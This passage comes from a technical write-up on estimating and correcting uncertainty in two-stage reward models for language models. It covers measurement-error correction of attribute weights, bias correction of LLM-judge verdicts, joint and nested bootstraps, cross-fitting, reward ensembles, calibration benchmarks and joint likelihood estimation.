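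With enough data, the corrected weights approach those that the same Bradley-Terry fit would give if every pair had trusted ratings. This holds even if the errors are differential or the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. The correction also accounts for the generated-regressor problem, because the validation sample measures the errors that all the scores share due to limited rating data. The developer therefore doesn't need a separate Murphy-Topel correction.

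This guarantee depends on how accurate the trusted ratings are, though. If each rater's error has a variance of 0.5 and the developer averages five raters, the average still has an error variance of 0.1. In the linear version of the example, the corrected weights would approach 0.88 and 0.06 instead of 1 and 0. The corrected weights also still reflect the preferences of whoever labeled the data, so if GPT-4 supplied the labels, they reflect GPT-4's preferences. The method requires a fixed list of coefficients, so a developer could fit one set of weights per type of prompt but could not directly correct a gating network like ArmoRM's. The usual intervals are also invalid if a constraint holds some weights at zero.

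The corrected weights apply to true attributes, but the reward has to use predicted ones, so each weight is divided by the judge's gain on that criterion, which is estimated from the validation sample. If a judge has a gain of 0.71, the average that Fan and colleagues found for Mistral-7B, a weight of 1 on the true attribute becomes $1/0.71 \approx 1.41$ on the judge's score.

### When the correction does more harm than good

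A correction replaces a bias with extra variance, which is a bad trade if the bias was small. Suppose a Bradley-Terry aggregator has one attribute with a true weight of 1, differences in the true attribute have variance 1, and there are so many unrated pairs that the naive standard error is negligible. For classical, normally distributed error, an approximate calculation gives:

| Reliability of the score difference | Naive bias | Corrected standard error, 200 rated pairs | Corrected standard error, 1,000 rated pairs |
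|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.073 | 0.033 |
| 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.061 |

With a reliability of 0.99, the correction doubles the typical error when there are 200 rated pairs and leaves it about the same when there are 1,000. With a reliability of 0.90, even 200 pairs are enough to reduce the error. Using the trusted ratings alone would give standard errors of 0.19 with 200 pairs and 0.083 with 1,000, so the predicted scores help in every row.

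Correlated attributes make the weights harder to estimate. If two attributes correlate at 0.95, the standard errors of weights estimated from trusted ratings alone roughly triple. This is a reason to collect more ratings or merge the two attributes, but not necessarily to skip the correction, because the bias usually grows too.

A developer can also apply part of the correction. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, derive the best fraction for the gradients used in training, and the same algebra works for a weight. If the naive bias is $B$ and the corrected estimate has variance $V$, the fraction that minimises the mean squared error is

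$$\alpha^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2+V}$$

For a reliability of 0.99 and 200 rated pairs, this means applying a fifth of the correction, which gives a typical error of 0.011, only slightly better than leaving the weight uncorrected. In practice $B$ is unknown, and estimating it from the same 200 pairs would lose some of this small gain. A partly corrected estimate also keeps some bias, so an ordinary interval around it doesn't have its stated coverage.

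### Correcting a judge's verdicts

A related correction applies to averages of a judge's verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate what share of a model's answers people would consider correct. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer, $q_0$ the chance that it rejects an incorrect one, and $\hat p$ the share it accepts. A formula from 1978, originally for medical screening, recovers the true share:

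$$\hat\mu=\frac{\hat p+\hat q_0-1}{\hat q_0+\hat q_1-1}$$

If a judge with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$ accepts 60% of answers, only 50% are actually correct.

Lee and colleagues estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from incorrect and correct answers that people have labelled, and they include the uncertainty of both in the interval:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)\approx\frac{1}{g^2}\Big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)+(1-\hat\mu)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat q_0)+\hat\mu^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat q_1)\Big], \qquad g=\hat q_0+\hat q_1-1$$

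Each variance on the right is that of a simple proportion, such as $\hat q_1(1-\hat q_1)/m_1$ for $m_1$ labelled correct answers.

Judging more answers shrinks only the first term, so the human labels again limit how far the uncertainty can fall. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones, these intervals had coverage near 95%, while the naive ones had nearly zero coverage at most accuracy levels. On win rates from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, coverage was 95–99%.

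It is less clear whether the judge was worth using. If $q_0=q_1$, the corrected estimate can have lower variance than the average of the human labels only when both exceed about 85%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

An advantage of the correction over PPI is that it stays valid when the test answers are better or worse overall than the labelled ones, as long as the judge's error rates on correct answers and on incorrect answers are the same in both sets. PPI assumes that the judge's average error is the same in both sets, but this average usually changes with the share of correct answers.

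The denominator $q_0+q_1-1$ is the judge's gain, in the sense used earlier for rubrics. Dividing by it corrects an average because the random errors cancel over many answers. Correcting for the gain alone isn't enough for an aggregator, because the random errors don't cancel there and still attenuate the weights.

### How close anyone has come with reward models

No published work appears to apply any of these corrections to the second-stage weights of a reward model. Several 2026 papers use similar ideas to correct preference labels instead. Frankel and colleagues combine a few human preferences with many AI-generated ones to train reward models and policies. They argue that a strictly unbiased correction is too noisy when human labels are scarce, and report better results from accepting some bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses human data to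 correct an AI judge's preferences in direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) ranks language models using both human and AI comparisons.

Correcting the labels would not repair the weights of a two-stage model, because the noise that biases them is in the attribute scores.

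The closest design is for grading students' written answers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REC-CBM*, first train a model to score an answer on several rubric dimensions, then freeze it and fit a second stage that turns those scores into a grade. Between the two, they add a layer that treats each score as the true value plus noise and computes the most likely true values $\mu$ from all the scores $s$ together:

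$$\mu = (\Lambda + D^{-1})^{-1}D^{-1}s$$

$D$ contains the noise variances, and $\Lambda$ is the inverse covariance of the true values. With the covariances from the worked example, this estimates helpfulness as 0.6 times the helpfulness score plus 0.2 times length, the same as regression calibration.

But Zhao and colleagues learn $D$ and $\Lambda$ during training, from a loss that depends on both the accuracy of the grades and agreement with human rubric ratings, so the learned variances needn't match the real measurement error. They also centre the true values on zero, the bottom of the rating scale, so the layer tends to pull scores towards the lowest mark instead of the average. And because the layer and the grader after it are both linear, together they can represent only grading rules that a linear grader could already learn from the raw scores. Zhao and colleagues report more accurate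 grades overall, but the correction layer can't improve accuracy by making the grader more flexible. More directly, it makes the weights more meaningful, because they apply to estimates of the true rubric scores instead of the noisy scores.

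## Resampling both stages and training reward ensembles

The variance formulas for a two-stage fit require derivatives of both stages, and they give no usable answer when the aggregator is a neural network like ArmoRM's. In a *bootstrap*, the developer instead repeatedly resamples the data with replacement, refits the model each time, and uses the spread of the results as the uncertainty estimate. This is easy to program but easy to get wrong, because the spread reflects only the steps that the developer repeats.

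### Three ways to resample

In the **pairs-only bootstrap**, the developer draws $n_2$ preference pairs with replacement, refits the aggregator and records the weights. The attribute scores are the same in every replicate, so the spread of the weights includes no error from the attribute predictor. In the earlier example, where the naive standard error was 0.020 and the first stage contributed 0.050, this bootstrap would give about 0.020 instead of the correct 0.054. The mistake is easy to make because bootstrap software usually takes one table of data, and the obvious table has one row per pair with the scores already filled in.

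**The joint bootstrap** resamples both the ratings and the pairs and refits both stages each time. The scores then vary between replicates about as much as they would with fresh ratings, so the standard error is about 0.054.

**The parameter-draw bootstrap** does not refit the heads. The developer draws head parameters from their estimated distribution, $\theta^{(b)} \sim N(\hat\theta, V_1)$, recomputes the scores, resamples the pairs and refits the aggregator. This also gives about 0.054, and it requires only the heads and $V_1$, not the original ratings. When several ratings describe the same response, as UltraFeedback's five do, their noise is probably correlated, so the draws for those heads should be correlated too.

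The parameter-draw bootstrap assumes that the ratings and the preference pairs are independent samples, which isn't true of ArmoRM's data. In the earlier extreme case, where the preference data repeat the ratings, the weight's true standard error is zero. A joint bootstrap also gives zero, as long as each replicate uses the same resampled responses in both stages. Parameter draws or a bootstrap that resampled the two datasets separately would give a positive standard error.

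A prompted judge has no fitted parameters to draw or refit, so the nearest equivalent is to vary the judge model or the wording of the questions it is given between replicates.

### The joint bootstrap, step by step

The rows of a preference dataset are seldom independent. UltraFeedback has several responses to each prompt, for example, and four responses make six possible pairs. If the contributions of those six pairs to the fit correlate at 0.2, the variance of the weights is $1 + 5 \times 0.2 = 2$ times what six independent pairs would give, so a bootstrap that resampled single pairs would report a standard error about 30% too small. The solution is to resample whole prompts:

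```
for b = 1, ..., B:
    draw prompts with replacement from all prompts in either dataset
    count[p] = number of times the draw includes prompt p
    for each attribute j:
        fit head j by least squares, weighting each rating by count[its prompt]
    score both responses in every pair with the new heads
    recompute the length penalties with the same counts
    w[b] = Bradley-Terry weights, weighting each pair by count[its prompt]
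    save w[b] together with the heads that produced its scores
report the standard deviation of w[1], ..., w[B]
```

If each annotator labelled many prompts, their habits also make their ratings dependent. The developer can draw annotators with replacement as well, and weight each row by the number of times its prompt was drawn multiplied by the number of times its annotator was drawn. This tends to slightly overstate the uncertainty. The method works for HelpSteer's 200 annotators if the data record who rated what. It can't work for UltraFeedback because GPT-4 is the only annotator, and resampling can't show how much the learned weights would change with another model's ratings.

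When the data come from a fixed list of sources, the draws should keep the number of prompts from each source constant. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* gives a stratified bootstrap that does this, but warns that it suits only a small number of large strata. ArmoRM's ten preference datasets would probably meet that condition.

About 200 replicates are enough for a standard error, since the estimate then has a typical error of 5%. Percentile intervals depend on the tails, so the usual advice is to use at least 2,000.

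The joint bootstrap is unreliable for heads with few ratings per coefficient. A resample contains only about 63% of the original prompts, so a head with 13,000 ratings would have roughly 8,200 distinct ratings to estimate 4,096 coefficients. The refitted heads would be much noisier than the original, and the bootstrap would overstate the uncertainty. Parameter draws avoid this problem, and regularising the heads or using fewer features also helps.

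A nested version shows which data to collect next. For example, the developer refits the attribute heads 20 times, and for each set of heads refits the aggregator to 10 resamples of the pairs. Variation between the 20 groups, after subtracting the part due to the pairs, comes from the heads. If this variation is larger than the variation due to the pairs, collecting more ratings will help more than collecting more pairs. Separating the two sources this way assumes that the datasets are independent.

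With its saved heads, each replicate is a complete reward model, $r^{(b)}(x,y) = w^{(b)\top}\hat a^{(b)}(x,y)$, so the spread of $r^{(b)}(x,y) - r^{(b)}(x,y')$ across replicates gives the uncertainty of a comparison between two responses. This spread already includes the delta method's covariance term, because each replicate's weights partly cancel the errors in its own heads. Combining weights from one replicate with heads from another would lose this cancellation and exaggerate the uncertainty.

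### Why resampling leaves the bias in place

A bootstrap simulates collecting new data by the same flawed process. In the worked example, noise in the helpfulness score changes the weights from 1 and 0 to 0.6 and 0.2. Every replicate fits the aggregator to scores with the same kind of noise, so the replicates cluster around 0.6 and 0.2. With a million pairs, the interval for the helpfulness weight is very narrow and far from 1. Kluger and colleagues note that naive estimates in general stay biased "even with infinite data". In their experiments, the bias was sometimes a third or more of the coefficient.

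One partial exception is that a joint bootstrap can estimate the bias that comes from having too few ratings. Refitting a head to resampled ratings adds the same amount of error again as the original head already had. Suppose this error has 5% as much variance as the signal and the true weight is 1. The original fit gives about 0.95 and the replicates average about 0.91. The gap of 0.04 estimates the bias, and adding it to the original fit gives a weight very close to 1. A percentile interval would be centred on 0.91 and so double the bias, which is a reason to report the standard deviation of the replicates instead of their percentiles. Resampling can't reveal a judge's random errors or wrong standards, because both are already in the saved scores.

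### Debiasing within the bootstrap

Removing the rest of the bias requires trusted ratings. Kluger and colleagues put their Predict-Then-Debias correction, described in the previous section, inside the bootstrap:

1. Resample the rated and unrated pairs together, with replacement.
2. Refit all three aggregators: predicted scores on the unrated pairs, predicted scores on the rated pairs, and trusted ratings on the rated pairs.
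3. After all the replicates, estimate one tuning matrix from them and use it to combine the three fits in each replicate.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the corrected weights as the 95% interval.

The attribute heads stay frozen throughout. Freezing them would be a mistake in an uncorrected bootstrap, but it's valid here because the correction already accounts for errors in the heads.

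Most of the computing time goes on the unrated pairs. With a million of them and 2,000 replicates, the developer would fit the largest model 2,000 times. The faster version fits it once and uses the variance matrix from standard software to replace each later refit with a random draw from the matching normal distribution. Only the two fits to the rated pairs need resampling. The random draws can be made separately because the unrated fit is essentially uncorrelated with the other two in large samples. With 1,000 rated pairs, each replicate takes a fraction of a second.

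Kluger and colleagues compared the full bootstrap, the faster bootstrap and a formula based on the central limit theorem, wherever each was practical. Across seven experiments with 500 simulations each, the three methods gave confidence intervals with similar width and coverage, so they recommend choosing by running time and convenience. The formula is the fastest but needs the covariance between two fits, which most software doesn't report. They also provide a version of the bootstrap that resamples whole clusters, which a developer should use when people rated all the responses to some prompts and none to others. The faster bootstrap still works in that case if the variance of the large fit accounts for the clustering.

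### Cross-fitting

An attribute head's scores look too accurate on the responses that trained it, because least squares fits part of the noise in their ratings. If the aggregator learns from those scores, it learns weights for inputs that it will never see again. *Cross-fitting* avoids this by making sure that the head scoring a response never trained on it:

1. Split the prompts into, say, 20 groups, keeping all the responses to a prompt together.
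2. For each group, train the heads on the other 19 and score the responses in the group.
3. Pool the scores from all the groups and fit the aggregator to them.
4. Retrain the heads on all the ratings for use in the final reward model.

Preference pairs from datasets without ratings can use the final heads directly, since those heads have never seen their responses.

The size of the problem depends on the number of ratings per coefficient. Suppose that the rating noise has the same variance as the signal, which we can set to 1, and that a head has 4,096 coefficients. To see the effect on the aggregator, take an attribute that nobody values, and suppose that one-off errors in its ratings also affect the preference labels, because the same GPT-4 ratings produced both. For a linear aggregator with this single attribute:

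| | 13,000 ratings | 240,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance in the scores of training responses | 0.32 | 0.017 |
| Noise variance in the scores of new responses | 0.46 | 0.017 |
| Fitted weight on the worthless attribute, ordinary scores | 0.24 | 0.017 |
| Fitted weight on the worthless attribute, cross-fitted scores | 0 | 0 |

Cross-fitting matters for a head with 13,000 ratings, though a head with 240,000 barely needs it. With few ratings, it's also worth splitting them into many groups. Using five groups leaves only 10,400 ratings to train each head and raises the noise variance in the scores from 0.46 to about 0.65, while using 20 raises it to only 0.50.

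Cross-fitting removes one-off errors that the scores and labels share, but it does not remove GPT-4's consistent mistakes or attenuation. The cross-fitted scores are noisier than in-sample ones, which is appropriate because the deployed heads will be about as noisy on new responses.

The backbone can leak information as well. ArmoRM's backbone had already been trained as a reward model, and if it learned from some of the same responses, its features are in-sample even when the heads are not. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) found a clear case of this in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, when they added attribute heads to two existing reward models and trained them on HelpSteer 2. One of the models, Skywork, had already been trained on that dataset, and ordinary heads slightly lowered its RewardBench score, from 92.5 to 92.0. The other had not, and its score rose from 84.4 to 88.3. The cleanest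 way to avoid leaks is to use separate data for each step. In an experiment on census records, for example, Kluger and colleagues trained their predictor of disability status on the previous year's census.

A developer who combines cross-fitting with the joint bootstrap has to assign prompts to groups before resampling. Otherwise, one copy of a prompt could train a head while another copy counts as unseen.

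### What each design costs

Whether the backbone is frozen affects the compute needed for resampling far more than the choice of bootstrap does. Anyone with ArmoRM's saved features can refit both stages without running the language model again, and Wang and colleagues trained the gating network on a single workstation GPU.

The rough estimates below assume an 8-billion-parameter backbone, half a million rated responses, a million pairs, 500 tokens per prompt and response combined, a fast CPU, and a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. The features need to be extracted only once, which takes about 14 GPU-hours, and they occupy under 30 gigabytes.

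| What the developer repeats | One replicate | 200 replicates | 2,000 replicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear aggregator only | 1 second | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Parameter draw, scoring, linear aggregator | 5 seconds | 15 minutes | 3 hours |
| Heads, scoring, linear aggregator | 20 seconds | 1 hour | 11 hours |
| Backbone, heads, scoring, linear aggregator | 20 GPU-hours | 4,000 GPU-hours | 40,000 GPU-hours |

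Cross-fitting with 20 groups multiplies the compute needed to fit the heads by up to 20. If the backbone also needs cross-fitting, a single pass takes hundreds of GPU-hours before any resampling begins.

A gating network is also quick enough to retrain many times. ArmoRM's has about 6 million parameters and trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 1,024, or roughly ten passes through the preference data. That should take a few minutes per replicate, so 200 replicates fit into a day. The developer then has 200 sets of weights for any prompt and can see how much they vary. Some of that variation will come from the network's random initialisation rather than the data.

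For a model like ArmoRM, resampling the first stage takes too little compute to justify leaving it out. Resampling a prompted judge's saved verdicts also takes little compute, but trying another judge takes much more. With 13 questions per response, rescoring a million pairs would require 26 million new verdicts.

### Reward ensembles

When the backbone is trainable, refitting the model hundreds of times takes too much compute. Developers instead train a *reward ensemble*, a handful of reward models that differ in random seed, data or both. They use the spread of the models' rewards to estimate uncertainty, as they would use the spread of bootstrap replicates.

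With so few members, the spread is a rough estimate. Even if the members were perfect bootstrap draws, the standard deviation across three of them would have a typical error of nearly 50%. The error would be about a third with five members and about a sixth with 20.

More importantly, an ensemble captures only the differences between its members:

| What differs between members | What their disagreement reflects | What they still share |
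|---|---|---|
| Seeds of linear heads on frozen features | Almost nothing, if training converges | Features, data, labels |
| Seeds of small neural heads on frozen features | Different ways of using the same features | Features, data, labels |
| Adapters or full fine-tuning seeds | Different changes to the features | Pretraining, data, labels |
| Pretraining seeds | Different representations of language | Data, labels |
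| Resampled training data | Luck in which examples developers collected | Systematic errors in the labels |

Least squares has a single solution when the features aren't redundant, and so does the regularised Bradley-Terry loss for a linear head. Refitting ArmoRM's heads with a new seed would therefore return the same heads, and the ensemble would show no uncertainty. To get meaningful disagreement from linear heads on frozen features, the developer has to resample the ratings, which is the joint bootstrap again.

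An *adapter* is a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), lets each ensemble member change the backbone's features without storing another full copy of the backbone. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) uses even fewer resources by training one backbone with three linear heads. When used to train a policy, this shared model performed about as well as three separate reward models, with less memory and less training time. Each separate model was trained for three passes through the data, while the shared one needed only one. This could mean that three heads are diverse enough, or that three models fine-tuned from the same starting point aren't very diverse either. The experiments used a 1.3-billion-parameter model, so they aren't enough to determine which explanation is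 right.

#### What a shared backbone hides

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, provide the best evidence on this. They pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, which performed almost identically on ordinary test data. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, chose the better summary of a Reddit post 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

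They differed much more when they picked the best of several responses. Given 16 responses, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different winners more than half the time. Eisenstein and colleagues then took each model's top-scoring response and scored it with the others. Models from the same pretraining run gave it a higher score than models from other runs did. Reward models that share a pretrained backbone also share some of its mistakes, so their agreement makes a response look more reliable than it is. The gap didn't close as the models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

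Pretraining several large language models just to measure uncertainty is rarely practical. Existing backbones from different developers are a reasonable substitute, although they were probably trained on much of the same text.

Even using a different pretraining run for each ensemble member doesn't expose errors that come from the preference data. In one of Eisenstein and colleagues' examples, every ensemble member gave a positive reward to a long reply that didn't answer the question. A two-stage ensemble would miss the same kind of error if GPT-4 rated every training response and overrated long ones.

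#### Putting rewards on the same scale

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between rewards, so each member of an ensemble can add its own constant to the rewards for a prompt. Two members might then give 3 and 13 to the same response and still agree about every comparison. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which keeps them centred around zero. It is simpler to measure disagreement on the margin between two responses, where the constants cancel. Heads trained on absolute ratings don't have this problem, because the ratings fix the scale.

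To get a preference probability that allows for the members' disagreement, the developer should average their probabilities instead of converting their average margin.

#### An ensemble with attribute heads

Lou and colleagues come closest to an ensemble of two-stage reward models. Each of the three models in their ensemble predicts a mean and a variance for every attribute, then combines the attributes with weights. They treat the predicted variances as aleatoric uncertainty and the largest gap between any two models' rewards as epistemic uncertainty. They report that rewards with low uncertainty are much more reliable.

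They call this a bootstrap ensemble, but the members differ only in random seed, head initialisation and the mini-batches they train on. All three members start from the same reward model and learn from the same dataset. Their setup also allows the attribute weights to be fixed in advance, in which case disagreement between members can't include any uncertainty about how to combine the attributes. Refitting an aggregator for each member, on its own resample of preference pairs, would add this uncertainty with very little extra compute.

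The predicted variances have another problem. Lou and colleagues' most accurate version draws a random score $r = \mu + s\alpha$ from its predicted distribution, where $\alpha$ is standard normal noise, and minimises the squared error against the true rating $R$. Averaged over the noise, that loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu + s\alpha - R)^2\big] = (\mu - R)^2 + s^2$$

The loss is lowest when $s = 0$, however much raters disagree, so training pushes the predicted spread towards zero, and whatever spread remains isn't an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The other version, which maximises the likelihood of the ratings, does estimate the spread properly, but it scored 91.7 on RewardBench against 92.9 for this one, so a more accurate reward model can have less meaningful uncertainty.

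### How well calibrated is the uncertainty?

A reward model is *calibrated* if, among all the pairs where it gives one response a 70% chance of winning, that response wins 70% of the time. Because calibration describes averages, a calibrated model may still fail to identify which of its predictions are likely to be wrong. Early experiments found a wide gap between calibration and this ability.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned ensembles from a single pretrained model on human comparisons of summaries. The averaged probabilities were well calibrated. To test whether disagreement among members predicted errors, they trained an *oracle* on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from the oracle and compared the error of each prediction with the members' disagreement.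 The rank correlation was only 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the latter corresponding to about 13% of the variance. Part of the increase is probably because disagreement can be estimated more precisely with more members.

Gleave and Irving also bootstrapped the data. For each ensemble member, they gave every comparison a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability, which has the same mean and variance as the counts in an ordinary bootstrap. This improved the correlation slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Having humans label the new comparisons on which the members disagreed most was no better than choosing comparisons at random. They suspected that the shared pretrained model was the cause, and the later experiments with separate pretraining runs support this. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the summarisation task is partly responsible, since more open-ended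 instructions may leave more epistemic uncertainty to detect. The models were small by current standards, with at most 1.3 billion parameters.

#### RewardUQ

*RewardUQ*, the ETH Zurich comparison from February 2026, is a more recent and more systematic test. It covers four methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small neural heads on a frozen backbone;
- an ensemble of 8 LoRA adapters;
- *Monte Carlo dropout*, which switches off random parts of a fine-tuned model's final features, here in 20 different ways, and compares the resulting rewards;
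- a *Bayesian linear head*, the method described earlier that computes the reward's standard deviation from a formula.

The backbones were Qwen 3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork reward models built on Qwen 3. The ETH Zurich team trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested on RewardBench.

Each method gives a reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, and the bounds are $r \pm \beta u$ for a chosen multiplier $\beta$. A prediction counts as *confident* if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. A good method is often confident when it ranks the pair correctly and seldom when it doesn't. With $W$ for the share of pairs ranked correctly, $CT$ for the share ranked both confidently and correctly, and $CF$ for the share ranked confidently but wrongly, the main score is

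$$\frac{CT}{W+0.2(1-W)} - \frac{CF}{(1-W)+0.2W}$$

Suppose a model ranks 80% of pairs correctly. It is confident and correct on 50% of all pairs and confident and wrong on another 5%, which gives it a score of 0.46. With its uncertainty set to zero, the same model would be confident about every pair and still score 0.40. A good score can therefore come much more from accurate ranking than from useful uncertainty.

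The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of neural heads when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Heads on a frozen backbone did much better with a Skywork reward model than with a general-purpose Qwen model. With Qwen, adapters and dropout had the advantage because they can change the features. The ETH Zurich team conclude that most earlier work, which started from general-purpose models, could have done better with a backbone already tuned for reward modelling. ArmoRM already uses such a backbone, but this also makes leaks between stages more likely.

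Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the team attribute to overconfidence. As models grew, the share of confident correct predictions rose faster than the share of confident wrong ones fell.

To measure calibration, *RewardUQ* groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the actual win rate. This *expected calibration error* was typically below 0.10, so a stated 80% could mean an actual win rate of 70% or 90%. The corresponding error for the bounds was typically below 0.04, and the 0.01 mentioned earlier is for the two models the team examined most closely. The ensemble of neural heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did much worse, and the team thinks it was overfitting.

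These figures are encouraging but easy to overrate. The evaluation includes every pair in both orders, so a model that always predicted 50% would have a calibration error of zero, and the smaller models' predictions did cluster around 50%. The team also chose each method's settings partly for good calibration on UltraFeedback.

The bounds have no fixed confidence level either. Requiring two intervals not to overlap ignores the correlation between the errors in the two rewards. In the earlier example, the difference between two rewards had a standard deviation of 0.45, but the overlap rule would treat it as 2. The Bayesian head instead understates uncertainty. To save computation, its formula omits weights that are never larger than 1/4. When regularisation is weak, this cuts the standard deviation at least in half, and the chosen multiplier of 0.5 halves the interval again. The results are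 useful for comparing methods, but a developer who needs 95% intervals should compute them for the margin and check their coverage by simulation.

All four methods are also single-stage, so *RewardUQ* offers no direct evidence about rewards built from attribute scores. Its metrics would carry over easily if each complete refit of the heads and aggregator were treated as one ensemble member.

#### Hard labels and false certainty

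Some miscalibration comes from the labels, whatever the method. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that reward variance is useful only if it tracks true epistemic uncertainty, and that training on hard labels makes this less likely. An annotator who is 51% sure that the first response is better produces the same hard label as one who is 99% sure. The paper recommends recording the annotator's confidence and training with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the predicted and the stated probability.

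The Bradley-Terry loss gives calibrated probabilities in large samples if each label is one person's actual, somewhat random choice and the model is flexible enough. The probabilities can be overconfident when each label instead records only which response had the higher probability or rating. In UltraFeedback's preference pairs, for example, the response with the higher GPT-4 rating always wins, however small the difference. An aggregator trained on these pairs learns how reliably the attribute scores predict which response GPT-4 rated higher. Its prediction can be close to certain even for a pair that would split human readers evenly. Resampling the labels, or training more models on them, would reproduce the same false certainty in every replicate.

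## Training both stages together

In every method so far, ratings determine the attribute scores and the scores determine the weights, but the preference labels never change the scores. Joint estimation lets the labels affect the scores by fitting both stages with a single likelihood, in which the true attributes are unobserved variables.

### One likelihood for ratings and preferences

Take a reward model with two attributes, helpfulness and correctness, and let $h$ be the backbone's features for a response. The joint model has three parts:

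$$a = \Theta^\top h + v, \qquad z = a + e, \qquad P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma(w_1\Delta a_1 + w_2\Delta a_2)$$

The vector $z$ holds the human ratings. The term $v \sim N(0,T)$ is whatever the features miss about the two attributes, and $e \sim N(0,S)$ is noise in the ratings. Nobody observes $a$, so the likelihood averages over it. If no response appears in both datasets, it is

$$L(\Theta,T,S,w) = \prod_{j} N\big(z_j;\, \Theta^\top h_j,\, T+S\big)\; \prod_{i} \int \sigma(w^\top \Delta a)\, N\big(\Delta a;\, \Theta^\top \Delta h_i,\, 2T\big)\, d\Delta a$$

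A preference depends on the two attribute differences only through their weighted sum, so the integral has one effective dimension. The logistic approximation from earlier sections then gives

$$\int \sigma(w^\top \Delta a)\,N(\cdot)\,d\Delta a \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{w^\top\Theta^\top\Delta h_i}{\sqrt{1+\pi\, w^\top T w/4}}\right)$$

A developer can maximise this with ordinary gradient methods. The denominator undoes the shrinkage that unexplained variation causes in a logistic aggregator. More importantly, $\Theta$ appears in both products. If the model gave the winner of pair $i$ a probability of $p_i$, that pair changes the coefficients of attribute $k$'s head in proportion to

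$$(1-p_i)\, w_k\, \Delta h_i$$

Freezing the first stage discards this term. With the term included, every surprising preference adjusts every head, and heads with larger weights change more.

A single preference label provides little information about an attribute. In the earlier worked example, a helpfulness score had an error variance of 0.5 and people valued helpfulness with a weight of 1. Suppose two responses have the same length and the same helpfulness score. The estimated gap in their true helpfulness is 0, with a variance of 0.3, and learning which response won raises the winner's estimated lead to only 0.14. One score difference provides at least as much statistical information as eight preference labels. But the ArmoRM head with the fewest ratings has nearly 80 preference pairs for every rating, so the preferences could still outweigh the ratings in a joint fit.

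We can't separate noise from weights using preferences alone, though. In the worked example, true weights of 1 and 0 with a noisy helpfulness score predict almost exactly the same preferences as weights of 0.57 and 0.19 with a noise-free score. Estimating the amount of noise requires other data, such as repeated ratings of the same response or a validation sample. Joint estimation therefore uses trusted ratings more efficiently but still requires them.

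### The one-step strategy in economics

Battaglia and colleagues call joint estimation the *one-step strategy*. Their theorem on two-step regression predicts intervals that have the right width but are centered on the wrong value, and they tested whether a joint likelihood fixes this. In their simulations, each of 10,000 observations has a hidden share between 0 and 1, observed only through a limited number of counted items. A covariate affects the hidden share, which in turn affects an outcome. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals over 200 simulations per row.

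| Items per observation | Effect on outcome, two-step | Effect on outcome, one-step | Effect of covariate, two-step | Effect of covariate, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57.5% | 95.5% | 0% | 92.0% |
| 25 | 63.5% | 96.5% | 0% | 95.5% |
| 100 | 85.0% | 97.5% | 0% | 94.5% |
| 200 | 91.0% | 96.0% | 2.5% | 96.5% |

The one-step intervals were only slightly wider than those from a regression on the true shares. These are very good results, but the data were simulated from the same model that the likelihood assumed, so they don't show how well the method works when that model is wrong.

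The real application used a survey of 916 chief executives, who recorded their activities in 15-minute blocks for a week. A topic model summarised each diary as one index, the share of time spent on a "leader" style of work, such as meeting other executives. With the full diaries, which averaged 88 activities, both strategies gave nearly the same estimate of the link between the index and log sales (0.400 for two-step and 0.402 for one-step). When Battaglia and colleagues kept only 10% of each diary, the two-step estimate fell to 0.211 and its interval included zero, while the one-step estimate was 0.439, with an interval from 0.153 to 0.711.

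The one-step estimate of the link between the index and having an MBA was less reassuring. It was 0.606 with the full diaries, twice the two-step estimate, but fell to 0.323 with the reduced ones. A correct model should give roughly the same estimate from less data, only with more uncertainty. The drop could be due to chance, since the two intervals overlap slightly, or to a wrong model.

The topic model's integral has no closed form, so Battaglia and colleagues sampled the hidden shares and the parameters together using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows gradients to propose large moves. One simulation, including all three estimation methods, took about six minutes on a V100 GPU. If the time grew in proportion to the data, a million observations would take about ten hours. That is practical for a linear aggregator on saved features, but sampling the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter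 backbone this way is infeasible.

### Shared backbones

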